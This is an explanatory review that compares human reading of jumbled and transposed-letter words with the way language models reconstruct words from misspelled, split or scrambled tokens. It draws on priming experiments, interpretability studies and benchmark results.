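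The result creates a dilemma for bigram theories. Without the distance limit, *cetupmor* keeps 13 of COMPUTER's 28 ordered letter pairs and *cifagnar* keeps only one, so counting shared pairs would have predicted an advantage for *cetupmor*. But without the limit, the theory would also have ranked *edisng* above *pesign*.

There are two reasons for caution: Davis created the theory that did best, and an experiment with 24 people can easily miss a small effect. For example, Adelman and colleagues found small but reliable speed-ups for drastic rearrangements such as *igndes*, although smaller studies of such primes had found none.

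### Single letters and the shape of the word

Most of these theories treat letters as abstract symbols and don't account for how similar two letters look. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading*, measured this similarity. People searched for one odd letter in a grid of identical ones, such as a W among Ns. A longer search implies that the two letters look more alike. Agrawal, Hari and Arun used the search times to construct ten artificial neurons, each responding more strongly to some letters than to others.

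The model's response to a string is a weighted sum of its responses to the single letters. For a neuron that responds to two letters with strengths A and B, the response to the pair AB is w₁A + w₂B, where the weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on position. The responses to AB and BA then differ by (w₁ − w₂)(A − B). This difference would be zero if the weights were equal, so the model's response depends on letter order only because some positions have larger weights than others. Although the model has no units for letter pairs, it predicted searches involving common pairs such as TH as accurately as those involving rare ones, which suggests that people do not need special detectors for common pairs in this task.

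Agrawal and colleagues then asked 16 people to decide whether strings were words. People should be slow to reject a nonword that looks like a real word, and they did take longer to reject lightly jumbled words such as *PENICL* (from *pencil*) than heavily jumbled ones such as *VTAOCE* (from *octave*). Across all the nonwords, the model's predictions correlated with response times at 0.70, close to the maximum of 0.84 that the consistency of the data allowed. Edit distance, a standard count of the changes needed to turn one string into another, correlated at only 0.36.

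The correlation of 0.70 is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted the position weights to the same response times. When they fitted the model to half of the participants and tested it on the other half, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.33 for edit distance. With weights taken from a visual search experiment, the model's correlation was 0.39. The model also did better than edit distance in another experiment, in which people had to identify jumbled words.

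Readers evidently recognise words mainly from their letters, and not, as is popularly believed, from their overall shape, meaning the outline formed by tall letters, short letters and letters with tails. The model has no information about outlines, yet it predicted most of people's performance in searches with lowercase and mixed-case strings, where outlines vary most. The Form Priming Project provides more direct evidence. Its primes were in lowercase and its targets in capitals, so *design* and DESIGN had quite different outlines, but *design* was still the best prime. The outline may help a little, since Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that jumbled words are easier to read when they keep their shape.

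A purely visual account also has trouble explaining the result of Marcet and colleagues. In the formula above, the difference between AB and BA shrinks as the two letters become more alike, so a word should be easier to read when its swapped letters look alike. Their participants showed no such advantage, at least when primes and targets were in different letter cases.

### Networks that learned to name words

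Psychologists designed the theories above to explain results like these. Yin and colleagues tested whether image-recognition networks, which were not designed for this purpose, could account for them as well. They took eleven networks already trained to classify photographs and trained them to name 1,000 words from pictures in varying fonts, sizes and positions. Each network named at least 98 percent of new pictures correctly. The researchers then showed each network the primes from the Form Priming Project and measured how closely its internal response to each prime resembled its response to the intact word.

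Seven of the networks were convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors across the whole image. The other four were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare every patch with every other. Yin and colleagues compared each network's ranking of the 28 kinds of prime with the human ranking, using Kendall's correlation. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

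| Networks | Correlation with human priming | Pairs of primes ranked in the same order as by people |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 0.49 to 0.71 | About 75 to 85% |
| Vision transformers | 0.25 to 0.38 | About 63 to 69% |

The convolutional networks matched the human results about as well as the purpose-built theories did, and often better. This similarity to people came from learning to read words, since networks trained to classify photographs but not words did much worse. Overlap between the pictures did not explain it, because raw pixel similarity had no significant correlation with human priming.

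The vision transformers named the words just as accurately, but apparently in a less human way. Two of the four rated strings like *dngise* as more similar to the original than strings like *desig*, whereas people got almost no help from *dngise* and a great deal from *desig*. Accuracy on intact words therefore poorly predicts which corrupted words a system will treat as similar to the original.

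Even the convolutional networks greatly underestimated how much half a word helps people. The best of them rated strings like *des* as hardly more similar to the whole word than unrelated strings were. Yin and colleagues also warn that a network can match human data for the wrong reasons, as when it recognises objects by texture while people use shape.

*Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (Agrawal and Dehaene, 2024) examined the units inside such networks trained on French words. Most of the word-specialised units in the next-to-last layer responded to particular letters at a particular place, counted from the beginning or the end of the word. This is closer to an approximate position code than to a code of letter pairs. The networks built up these positions from units that detect a letter near a blank space, which would help to explain why the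 last letter of a word loses its special importance when hash marks fill the spaces in a sentence.

### What the theories predict for a new distortion

Moving the first letter of a word to the end, which turns DESIGN into *esignd*, was not among the 28 kinds of prime tested. Slot coding gives *esignd* a score of zero and predicts no priming. Both versions of the bigram count give it the same score as *pesign*, because the five remaining letters keep their order and spacing, and so both predict a speed-up of roughly 29 milliseconds. Spatial coding also gives credit for the five letters that moved together, but none for the outer letters, and scores *esignd* somewhat below *pesign*. For a milder change, such as one swap in the middle of a longer word, every theory except slot coding would predict strong priming. Predictions are therefore safest for distortions close to those already tested,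 and the choice of theory matters more as the letters move further.

We could predict priming correctly and still not know whether people can understand the text. A 50-millisecond prime shows what a string calls to mind in the first moments of reading. *Des* primes DESIGN well, but a reader who saw *des* in a sentence could not be sure that it stood for *design* rather than *desk* or *desert*. A patient reader could unscramble *dngise*, even though it hardly primes DESIGN.

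Some distortions also rank differently in priming than in ordinary reading. A swap at the beginning of a word slows sentence reading far more than a swap in the middle, but in the Form Priming Project the effects of *edsign* and *desgin* differed by a statistically unreliable 2.4 milliseconds. The results also depend on the task. Adelman and Trifonova tested strings with a letter missing or added, and compared letters that occurred elsewhere in the word with letters that did not. This difference affected response times only for missing letters when people in a priming task decided whether the target was a word, and only for added letters when people judged whether two strings were the same, so no single similarity score can reproduce both patterns.

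A string with swapped letters also seems less similar to the original word the longer a reader looks at it. In *How time shapes letter position flexibility*, Romero-Ortells, Perea and colleagues (2026) showed Spanish readers strings such as *CHOLOCATE*, with two letters of *chocolate* swapped, and *CHOTONATE*, with the same two letters replaced. Participants had to wait for a signal before saying whether the string was a word. When the signal came after 750 milliseconds, they mistook swapped strings for words 9.6 percentage points more often than replaced ones. After 1,500 milliseconds, the difference was 2.9 points. In a second experiment, with the swapped or replaced letters in bold, the difference fell from 9.2 points to 2.0.

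Theories of approximate position explain the decline, because the reader's sense of where each letter stands sharpens over time. The small effect that remains is harder to explain this way. Romero-Ortells and colleagues attribute it to letter pairs that the string still shares with the real word, and they favour a combination of the two mechanisms. The decline also suggests that silent correction is most common in hurried reading. Given another second, most people notice that *CHOLOCATE* is misspelled, although they still know which word it stands for.

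## How language models rebuild words from broken tokens

Language models process text as tokens, not as the letter shapes that human readers start from. A misspelling can replace a familiar token with pieces that may never have appeared together in the model's training data. Several research groups have traced how models rebuild words from such pieces.

### One misspelled word inside a model

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and had them name the word, in this case *cygnet*. They then inserted stray characters into important words, which turned *young* into *youneg*. The tokenizer has a single token for *young* but splits *youneg* into *you* and *neg*, a common pronoun and a fragment.

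The model cannot tell from the two token numbers alone that *youneg* contains every letter of *young*. It has to rely on what it learned in training about *you* and *neg*, which probably includes something about their spelling. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Broken Tokens?* that the values a model stores for a token reflect its letters, especially in larger models.

The model passes these values through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network transforms the values at each token separately. Information never moves backwards, so the values at *neg* can depend on *you*, but not the reverse. The model therefore has to assemble a broken word at its last piece.

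Some of this process can be seen in a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running any text through it. The layer favours nearby tokens and tokens that belong together. In one part of the layer, the token *tarian* has its strongest link to *Liber*, the other half of *Libertarian*. A misspelling can produce a pair such as *you* and *neg*, for which the model may have learned no useful link.

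Tsuji and colleagues also looked for neurons, single units in the feed-forward networks, that respond to misspellings. A misspelled word usually has more tokens than an intact one, so to control for the extra tokens, they compared *youneg* with both the intact *young* and a correctly spelled *young* cut into *y* and *oung*. The neurons that responded most specifically to misspellings were common in the middle layers of every model, where information from the wider sentence comes in. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers.

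Switching off these neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered its accuracy on definitions with one misspelling from 86 to 73 percent, while switching off random neurons did no harm. But switching off the original neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled definitions, from 100 to 84 percent, so they are also used in general language processing, and models do not seem to have a separate spelling corrector.

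### How much an error disturbs the tokens

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how much different errors change the token sequence. They used token-edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original sequence into the new one, divided by the original length. The table shows this distance after dropping 10 percent of the words in a text or replacing 10 percent of its characters at random.

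| Tokenizer | Words dropped | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The ratio falls to about 4 at higher noise rates, so character edits disturbed the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as dropped words overall. Character noise causes part of this gap by hitting more words. If each character has a one-in-ten chance of replacement, a five-letter word has a 41 percent chance of at least one error, whereas dropping words at the same rate removes only 10 percent of them. The gap is smaller for a single edit. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and dropping one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that keyboard slips broke up tokens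 two to three times as much as added filler words, and that the filler words hardly affected accuracy.

Tao and colleagues described the resulting loss of performance with a decay curve:

retained quality = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

Retained quality is the score on the noisy text as a fraction of the score on the clean text. The noise rate ε is the share of characters or words that the researchers corrupted, from 0 to 0.5. A is the fraction of the quality that noise can destroy, and the decay rate k sets how quickly that fraction is lost as ε rises. The remaining 1 − A survives any amount of noise. With A = 1 and k = 1.5, corrupting 10 percent of the text leaves exp(−0.15), or about 86 percent of the original quality.

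The researchers first fitted the curve to nine sentence-embedding models, which convert sentences into rows of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. A was close to 1 for all nine. Their decay rates were between 1.41 and 1.57 when words went missing, and between 5.68 and 8.70 when characters changed. With 10 percent of words missing, the models kept 87 to 89 percent of their quality, compared with 51 to 63 percent when 10 percent of characters were wrong.

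Tao and colleagues measured how much the noise changed the next-token predictions of 18 large language models. The models again differed more under character noise. The spread between their curves (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) was 4.8 percent for character noise and 2.0 percent for missing words. Keyboard slips, scanning errors and swaps of neighbouring characters each produced spreads of about 5 percent. These differences are real but small, and the average curve of the other models predicted a new model's response to character noise with an error of 3.5 percent.

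Tokenizers seem to cause much of the divergence. Among the embedding models, the spread under character noise was 14.2 percent overall but only 5.6 and 8.6 percent within two groups that shared a tokenizer. When the researchers corrupted the same share of characters in longer and longer blocks, they damaged fewer words and so broke fewer tokens, and the spread shrank from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. The kind of corruption also matters. For the same token-edit distance, dropping words shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as misspelling them, presumably because a misspelled word still gives some clue to its meaning.

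A model's predictions can also change even when it understands the text. Of the 18 models, two of the largest, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, changed their predictions most under character noise. Yet Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models named more words correctly from misspelled definitions. This may be because a model that detects a misspelling predicts more of them, even if it has understood the word.

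### Two steps that rebuild a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account of detokenization in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens for Llama 2 7B and split each into two tokens without changing the spelling.

To measure success, they compared the model's values at the last piece with its values for the same word as a single token, both taken from the second-to-last layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They call this score canonicity because the single token is the word's standard, or canonical, form. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78 percent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24 percent of the time in the lowest fifth.

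A model can recover a word from one split but not from another. After *ad* + *vanced*, the model predicted continuations such as *technology*, much as it did after the intact word *advanced*. After *advance* + *d*, it predicted *raft* and *iet*, as if the final *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. The table gives more of the paper's examples, which were chosen from the words with the largest differences.

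| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *shown* | *sh* + *own* | 0.96 | *show* + *n* | 0.29 |
| *median* | *med* + *ian* | 0.92 | *media* + *n* | 0.26 |
| *gender* | *g* + *ender* | 0.98 | *ge* + *nder* | 0.36 |
| *cried* | *c* + *ried* | 0.92 | *cr* + *ied* | 0.29 |

These failures would be hard to predict by looking at the words. The model recovers *shown* far better from *sh* + *own* than from *show* + *n*, even though the second split preserves a related word and separates a meaningful ending.

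Busigin and Pinter then compared successful and failed splits that shared one piece. One set of 6,409 pairs shared the last piece, such as *po* + *or* (successful) and *err* + *or* (failed), so the difference had to come from information about the first piece. The other set of 6,254 pairs shared the first piece, such as *fo* + *lder* (successful) and *fo* + *od* (failed), so the difference had to come from how the model processed the last piece.

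The researchers located these differences by activation patching. They ran the model on the failed split, replaced one component's output with its output from the successful split, and let the model finish. If the component carries the crucial information, a run that began with *err* + *or* ends with values resembling those for *poor*. The score is the share of the gap between the failed and successful runs that the replacement closes.

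1. In pairs with the same last piece, replacing the attention output in the model's second layer closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention there carries a signal from the first piece to the last.
2. In pairs with the same first piece, replacing that attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap. Replacing the output of the same layer's feed-forward network closed 53 percent, so this network combines the signal with the last piece.

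The two 53 percent figures come from different tests and do not add up to a complete explanation. Each replacement also changed the model's behaviour. In the first test, the share of runs whose top prediction matched the successful word's rose from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the successful splits.

Attention also carries information between neighbouring words, so the researchers repeated the first test on ordinary two-word sequences such as *the cat* and *a cat*. On the same measure, the replacement closed 6 percent of the gap for these sequences, compared with 51 percent for split words. The signal seems to be used mainly for joining pieces of words.

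Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. In Llama 2 7B, the last piece held most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for those in three and layer 6 for those in six (counting from 0). The middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families, but at different depths. For words split into two pieces, the six models that use rotary encoding, which encodes the distance between tokens, had closed 80 percent of the gap by layers 1 to 3. The five models that learn a separate code for each position in the text took until layers 5 to 10, and BLOOM, which uses a third method, took until layer 5. None of the twelve had much more than 7 billion parameters, so these depths may not apply to today's leading models.

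The model's early values indicate whether a split will succeed. The researchers separately averaged the values for the most and least successful fifths of splits, then scored new splits by which average they were closer to. For Llama 2 7B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 means guessing. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The test left out the middle three-fifths of splits, which made it easier than a real one would be.

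These experiments show how models join pieces that spell a word correctly, such as *sh* and *own* for *shown*. They do not explain how a model reads *you* and *neg* as *young*, which also requires correcting the spelling. The method also works only for words that have a single token, which excludes most names and technical terms.

### Correct spelling in unusual tokens

If a misspelling harms a model mainly by breaking up tokens, correctly spelled text in the wrong tokens should do similar harm. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks in English. They either cut the text at random into valid but unusual tokens or gave the model one character per token. The table shows how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept. (Instruction tuning is the later training that teaches a model to answer requests.)

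| Model | Random cuts | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen lost less than a tenth of its performance even though nearly every word was split into pieces. Broken tokens alone therefore cannot explain a large loss from misspellings in a model like this, and the wrong letters must cause much of that loss. In OLMo, broken tokens alone reduce performance considerably.

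Language models handle text split into single characters by rebuilding the words internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the values inside a model came to resemble those of the whole-word tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, they recovered about 96 percent of the original tokens this way. Erasing the recovered words from the early layers lowered accuracy substantially, but erasing them from later layers made little difference. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the early layers impaired recovery.

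However, the share of recovered tokens does not predict how much accuracy different models lose. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered only 51 to 55 percent and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56 to 71 percent and lost more than 30 points. Qwen may understand some of the text in a way that this measure misses.

Models may also be unable to tell broken tokens from misspellings. Zheng and colleagues showed two versions of Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word in its normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The version without instruction tuning was right 48 percent of the time and the tuned version 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet both could repeat a correctly spelled word from unusual tokens more than 90 percent of the time. Mistaking correct words for errors is almost the reverse of silent correction,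 in which people overlook real errors.

The same experiments show why a garbled reply is poor evidence that a model has failed to understand a prompt. Models without instruction tuning answered character-by-character prompts with strings such as *haviin*, but their replies sometimes fitted the request. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models understand the words but imitate what look like misspellings in the prompt. Instruction tuning separates the request from the reply, so a tuned model can answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

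Tolerance grows gradually during training. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its initial training and measured how far unusual tokens and real typing errors shifted its internal values. Both kinds of shift shrank as training went on, except in the last layer, but neither disappeared. Performance on programming problems in unusual tokens then rose sharply with instruction tuning, as it did on the same problems in normal tokens.

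### Why English is a favourable case

English results do not carry over to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages on six tasks. Random cuts lowered performance by an average of 23.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen 3 8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma 3 12B. With one character per token, the losses were 41, 16 and 21 percent, respectively.

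Accuracy tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. The longer token sequences do not explain the losses. When the researchers chose unusual cuts that lengthened the sequence by no more than 5 percent, accuracy on science questions still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 78.3 to 73.0 percent in Arabic. In English it fell only from 88.0 to 87.9 percent.

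The pattern reverses when a tokenizer already splits a language into nearly single characters. Qwen's tokenizer does this to Telugu, for example, so forcing one character per token barely changes the tokenization. Doing so lowered Qwen's Telugu score only from 42.7 to 42.0 percent, though the score was already low.

People also find corrupted text harder to read in some languages, such as Hebrew, than in others. But a model's difficulty with a language depends partly on how many tokens its vocabulary has for that language and how much of the language was in its training data. The languages that are hardest to read when corrupted can therefore differ between models.

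### Predictions for misspelled text

Tokenizers have no equivalent of the transposed-letter effect, since swapping letters and replacing them can both break up the original token. Models should therefore benefit less consistently than people when letters are swapped rather than replaced, and the result for a particular word should depend on which pieces the tokenizer produces. Even knowing the pieces may not be enough to predict whether the model will recover the word, since *ad* + *vanced* works and *advance* + *d* does not.

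Training should make some misspellings much easier for a model to read than others. Web text is full of common slips such as *teh*, so a model has had many chances to learn what they mean. It has had few chances to learn the same letter swap in a rare technical term. People also find letter swaps harder to read in rare words, so models and people should show the same pattern.

Similarity to the intended word should still help models somewhat, because tokens carry some information about their letters and the typing errors in training data usually resemble the words people meant. But Altıntaş and colleagues point out that visually identical characters can have different computer codes. Replacing a Latin *a* with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changes nothing for a person but can give the model entirely different tokens, so visual similarity should help a model much less than it helps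 a person.

If a monitor and the model it protects have different tokenizers, making the monitor larger may not stop them from failing on different words. Altıntaş and colleagues found that differences in robustness between tokenizers persisted across model sizes, and concluded that tokenizer design matters more than the number of parameters.

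## Scrambled and enciphered text, people and models compared

Internal scrambling keeps only the first and last letters of a word in place, so an eight-letter word with six different inner letters can appear in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), one of which is the correct spelling. Readers can identify the word without searching through these orders, because usually only one word has the same first, last and inner letters.

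### How often scrambled words collide

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words that can turn into other words when their inner letters are scrambled. (Typoglycemia is a popular name for the ability to read words scrambled this way.) They alphabetized the inner letters of each word in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English, so that *embedding* became *ebddeimng*. Words with the same sorted form, such as *form* and *from*, can be scrambled into each other. Only 1,372 of the corpus's 1,094,782 different words, or about 0.12 percent, shared a sorted form with another word. When they sorted all the letters of each word, *listen* also matched *silent*, and the number rose to 13,904, or 1.27 percent.

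Collisions are more common in running text than these percentages suggest. Most of the million different words must be rare, but the words with twins include common words such as *from* (*form*), *could* (*cloud*) and *there* (*three*). Multiplying the number of words with twins by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for internal scrambling and 36 million for full scrambling. In a corpus of 100 million words, that is roughly one word in 40 and one word in three.

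The surrounding sentence usually shows which twin is right. Sperduti and Moreo tested this with BERT, which Google trained to fill in blanks and released in 2018. They blanked out each word that had a twin and checked whether BERT rated the right word above its twins. It did 96.6 percent of the time for internal scrambling and 97.0 percent for full scrambling. BERT did badly on a few pairs, preferring *spectre* to *sceptre* in only 39 percent of the sentences where *spectre* was correct.

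Real scrambled text would be harder, because the rest of each sentence in this test had normal spelling. In many pairs, such as *with* and *whit*, one word is also so much more common that a reader could ignore the sentence and always pick that word.

Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia: one on normal text, one on words with their inner letters sorted, and one on words with all their letters sorted. The table shows their average scores on GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tasks.

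| Training text | 0.5 million steps | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | – | – | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.694 |

With extra training, the model trained on words with sorted inner letters almost caught up with the normal one, while the model trained on fully sorted words did not improve. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that internal scrambling preserves most of the information in a text and that full scrambling loses some. But the final gap between the two is only 0.015 and comes from one model of each kind. The researchers also left words of fewer than four letters alone, which kept *who* and *how* distinct. Full scrambling would probably have done more harm if they had sorted those words too.

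### How far Llama models repair a scrambled word

In that experiment each word always had the same sorted spelling, so the models could learn that spelling like a new word. A model trained on normal text has a harder task, because a familiar word can appear in any of hundreds of scrambled forms. Wei and colleagues studied this task in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

They used 7,556 text samples, each with a target word of at least ten letters that was a single token when spelled correctly. They shuffled a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the word's inner letters, always in one unbroken run. Shuffling half of *relationship*, for example, gave *relatinioshp*. They used cosine similarity to compare the model's values at the last piece of the scrambled word with its values for the intact word. This is nearly the same as Busigin and Pinter's canonicity score for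 split words.

At the start of the model, the representation of the scrambled word did not resemble that of the intact word. The similarity rose from layer to layer. For the lightest scrambling, it came close to 1 by the final layer, but it reached only about 0.5 when all the inner letters were out of order.

The lightest scrambling affected a quarter of a word's internal letters, which is two letters in a ten-letter word, so it was often a single swap of neighbouring letters. Such swaps slow human readers by about 10 percent, and both people and models handle them well. The eye-tracking experiments did not test full internal scrambling, so people and models cannot be compared as directly on it.

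A score of 0.5 does not mean that the model understood half of the word. Wei and colleagues showed that lower scores went with larger changes in the model's predictions for the following text, but they did not ask the models to name the words. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that large models treat such words as unrelated to the originals.

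Another experiment casts doubt on that explanation. In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) shuffled all the inner letters of each word in mathematics problems and asked eight models to correct the spelling. The larger version of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, scored 86 percent, while the smaller one, with 8 billion, scored 55 percent. The late drop in similarity may occur because a model's last layers prepare its next prediction, which can change even when the model has understood the word.

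Wei and colleagues also found that, as scrambling increased, the last piece of a word directed more attention to the word's own pieces. Certain attention heads, which are separate channels for carrying information between tokens, accounted for most of this attention at every level of scrambling. The increase may partly be an artefact, because the measure adds up attention over all of a word's pieces, and a badly scrambled word is likely to have more of them.

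### What context contributes

To test the role of context, Wei and colleagues replaced some or all of the other words in the text with underscores. This hardly changed the scores. Under light scrambling, scores fell slightly when no context remained, and even under full internal scrambling the models did not rely on context any more than they had under light scrambling.

The design of the experiment made this result likely. Information in a Llama model moves only forwards, so removing words could change the score only if they came before the scrambled word. The target words were also long, and long words seldom share all their letters with another word, so there was little ambiguity for context to resolve. The model might still use context later, when it answers a question about the text.

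Other models sometimes produce a plausible word that doesn't match the letters. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that *DeepSeek-OCR*, a model that transcribes text from images, read *ayreadl* correctly as *already* but read *eepetadr*, a scrambled form of *repeated*, as *expected*. *Expected* is a common word and shares six of its eight letters with *repeated*. This is a single example from a different kind of model, but it shows the risk of relying on plausibility when letters are scrambled.

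### Do people match whole-word shapes?

Wei and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say recognise words mainly by matching the shape of the whole word and use context when the shape is not enough. But *The Science of Word Recognition* (Larson, 2005; first published in 2004), the essay they cite for the claim about shape, explains why psychologists gave up the word-shape model in favour of letter recognition. Language Hat's blog post *Word Recognition* quotes the essay's conclusion: "Word shape is no longer a viable model of word recognition."

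Larson held the same view a decade later. *Sitka* (Larson and Carter, 2015), a chapter about the design of a typeface, cites the essay as evidence that people first recognise individual letters and then build the word from them. It also cites a 2012 textbook by Rayner and others for this point, while Yu and colleagues cite the same textbook for the claim that people rely on the overall shape of words.

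The second half of the contrast also has weak support. Wei and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Rayner and colleagues for the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps people infer badly scrambled words from context, but that study recorded eye movements, not brain activity. Other eye-tracking research has found that context does help people read disordered words. But people, like the Llama models, start from the letters, so people and the models may differ less than Wei and colleagues suggest.

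### When every letter moves

Human data predict that fully scrambled text should be unreadable at a glance. Swaps at the beginning of a word disrupt sentence reading the most, and full scrambling usually moves both the first and last letters. In the Form Priming Project, even *dngise*, which keeps its first letter, hardly sped up recognition of DESIGN. A fully scrambled word is an anagram, and an eight-letter word with no repeated letters has 40,320 possible orders. People can solve anagrams given time, but a page of them would take hours.

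It was therefore surprising that GPT-4 could restore such text almost perfectly, as Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) found in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They scrambled 418 sentences in three ways and asked the models to recover the originals. The sentences came from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

They measured success by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

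recovery rate = 1 − (distance left after the repair ÷ distance created by the scrambling)

Fully scrambled sentences averaged about 135 edits from the originals, and GPT-4's reconstructions averaged 5.5. The table gives the recovery rates when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | All letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
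| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 70% | 19% |
| Falcon 180B | 83% | 58% | Below 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71% | 42% | Below 0 |

A rate below zero means the model's answer was further from the original than the scrambled sentence was. As human data would suggest, the four weaker models recovered less as more of the outer letters were scrambled, but GPT-4 was almost unaffected.

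The scrambling left some clues. The researchers kept numerals intact, and capital letters stayed capital when they moved, so *oJn amRh* still shows that the name *Jon Rahm* begins with J and R. But most words have no capitals, so capitals cannot explain the whole result.

A model can fail to restore a text because it misunderstood the instruction, so Cao and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. GPT-4 answered 97.7 percent correctly with normal passages and 93.4 percent with fully scrambled ones. When random letters replaced the words, it still got 62.1 percent, by guessing or from general knowledge. Scrambled passages therefore gave GPT-4 about 88 percent of the benefit of normal ones:

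(93.4 − 62.1) ÷ (97.7 − 62.1) ≈ 0.88

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4 to see how it did this. Yang and colleagues have since shown that smaller models rebuild words from single-character tokens, but their experiment kept the letters in order. Cao and colleagues suggested that the ability might come from errors in the training data or from the model's size. To test the first idea, they trained one copy of Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia text with fully scrambled words and another on text with neighbouring letters swapped, which resembles ordinary typing errors.

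Both copies became much better, by about the same amount, at repairing text whose words kept their first and last letters. The copy trained on full scrambling also began to recover fully scrambled text, and did so better than the far larger Falcon 180B. A model trained on many ordinary typing errors may therefore learn to read internal scrambling without having been trained on it.

### Which letters matter most to models

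Swapped letters slow human readers most at the beginning of a word, less at the end and least in the middle. Yu and colleagues found part of the same order in models when they altered every word of grade-school mathematics problems and recorded the percentage that each model solved.

| Model | Normal | Last two letters swapped | First two letters swapped | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Word reversed |
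|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.3 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.0 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 76.0 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.3 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

Across eight models and three kinds of question, swaps at the beginning did more harm than swaps at the end in 21 of 24 comparisons. All three exceptions came from yes-or-no questions, where guessing and general knowledge hide much of the effect. GPT-4o scored 91.3 percent on those questions both with normal text and with every word fully shuffled.

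The column for inner letters involves shuffling all of them, whereas the columns for the first and last letters involve one swap each. Comparing these columns therefore does not show that the middle of a word matters more to models than its ends.

Cao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by always keeping two letters in place in each scrambled word. Models generally did worst when the two letters were in random positions, better when one was the last letter, better still when one was the first, and best when they were the first and last. The order was less regular on questions about news, where the differences were small.

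Together, the two studies suggest that models, like people, depend most on a word's first letter, then on the last, then on the inner ones. A test comparing a single swap in the middle of a word with a single swap at its end is still missing. Yu and colleagues raised the number of altered inner letters from one to four, and accuracy generally fell, but this does not compare the middle with the end.

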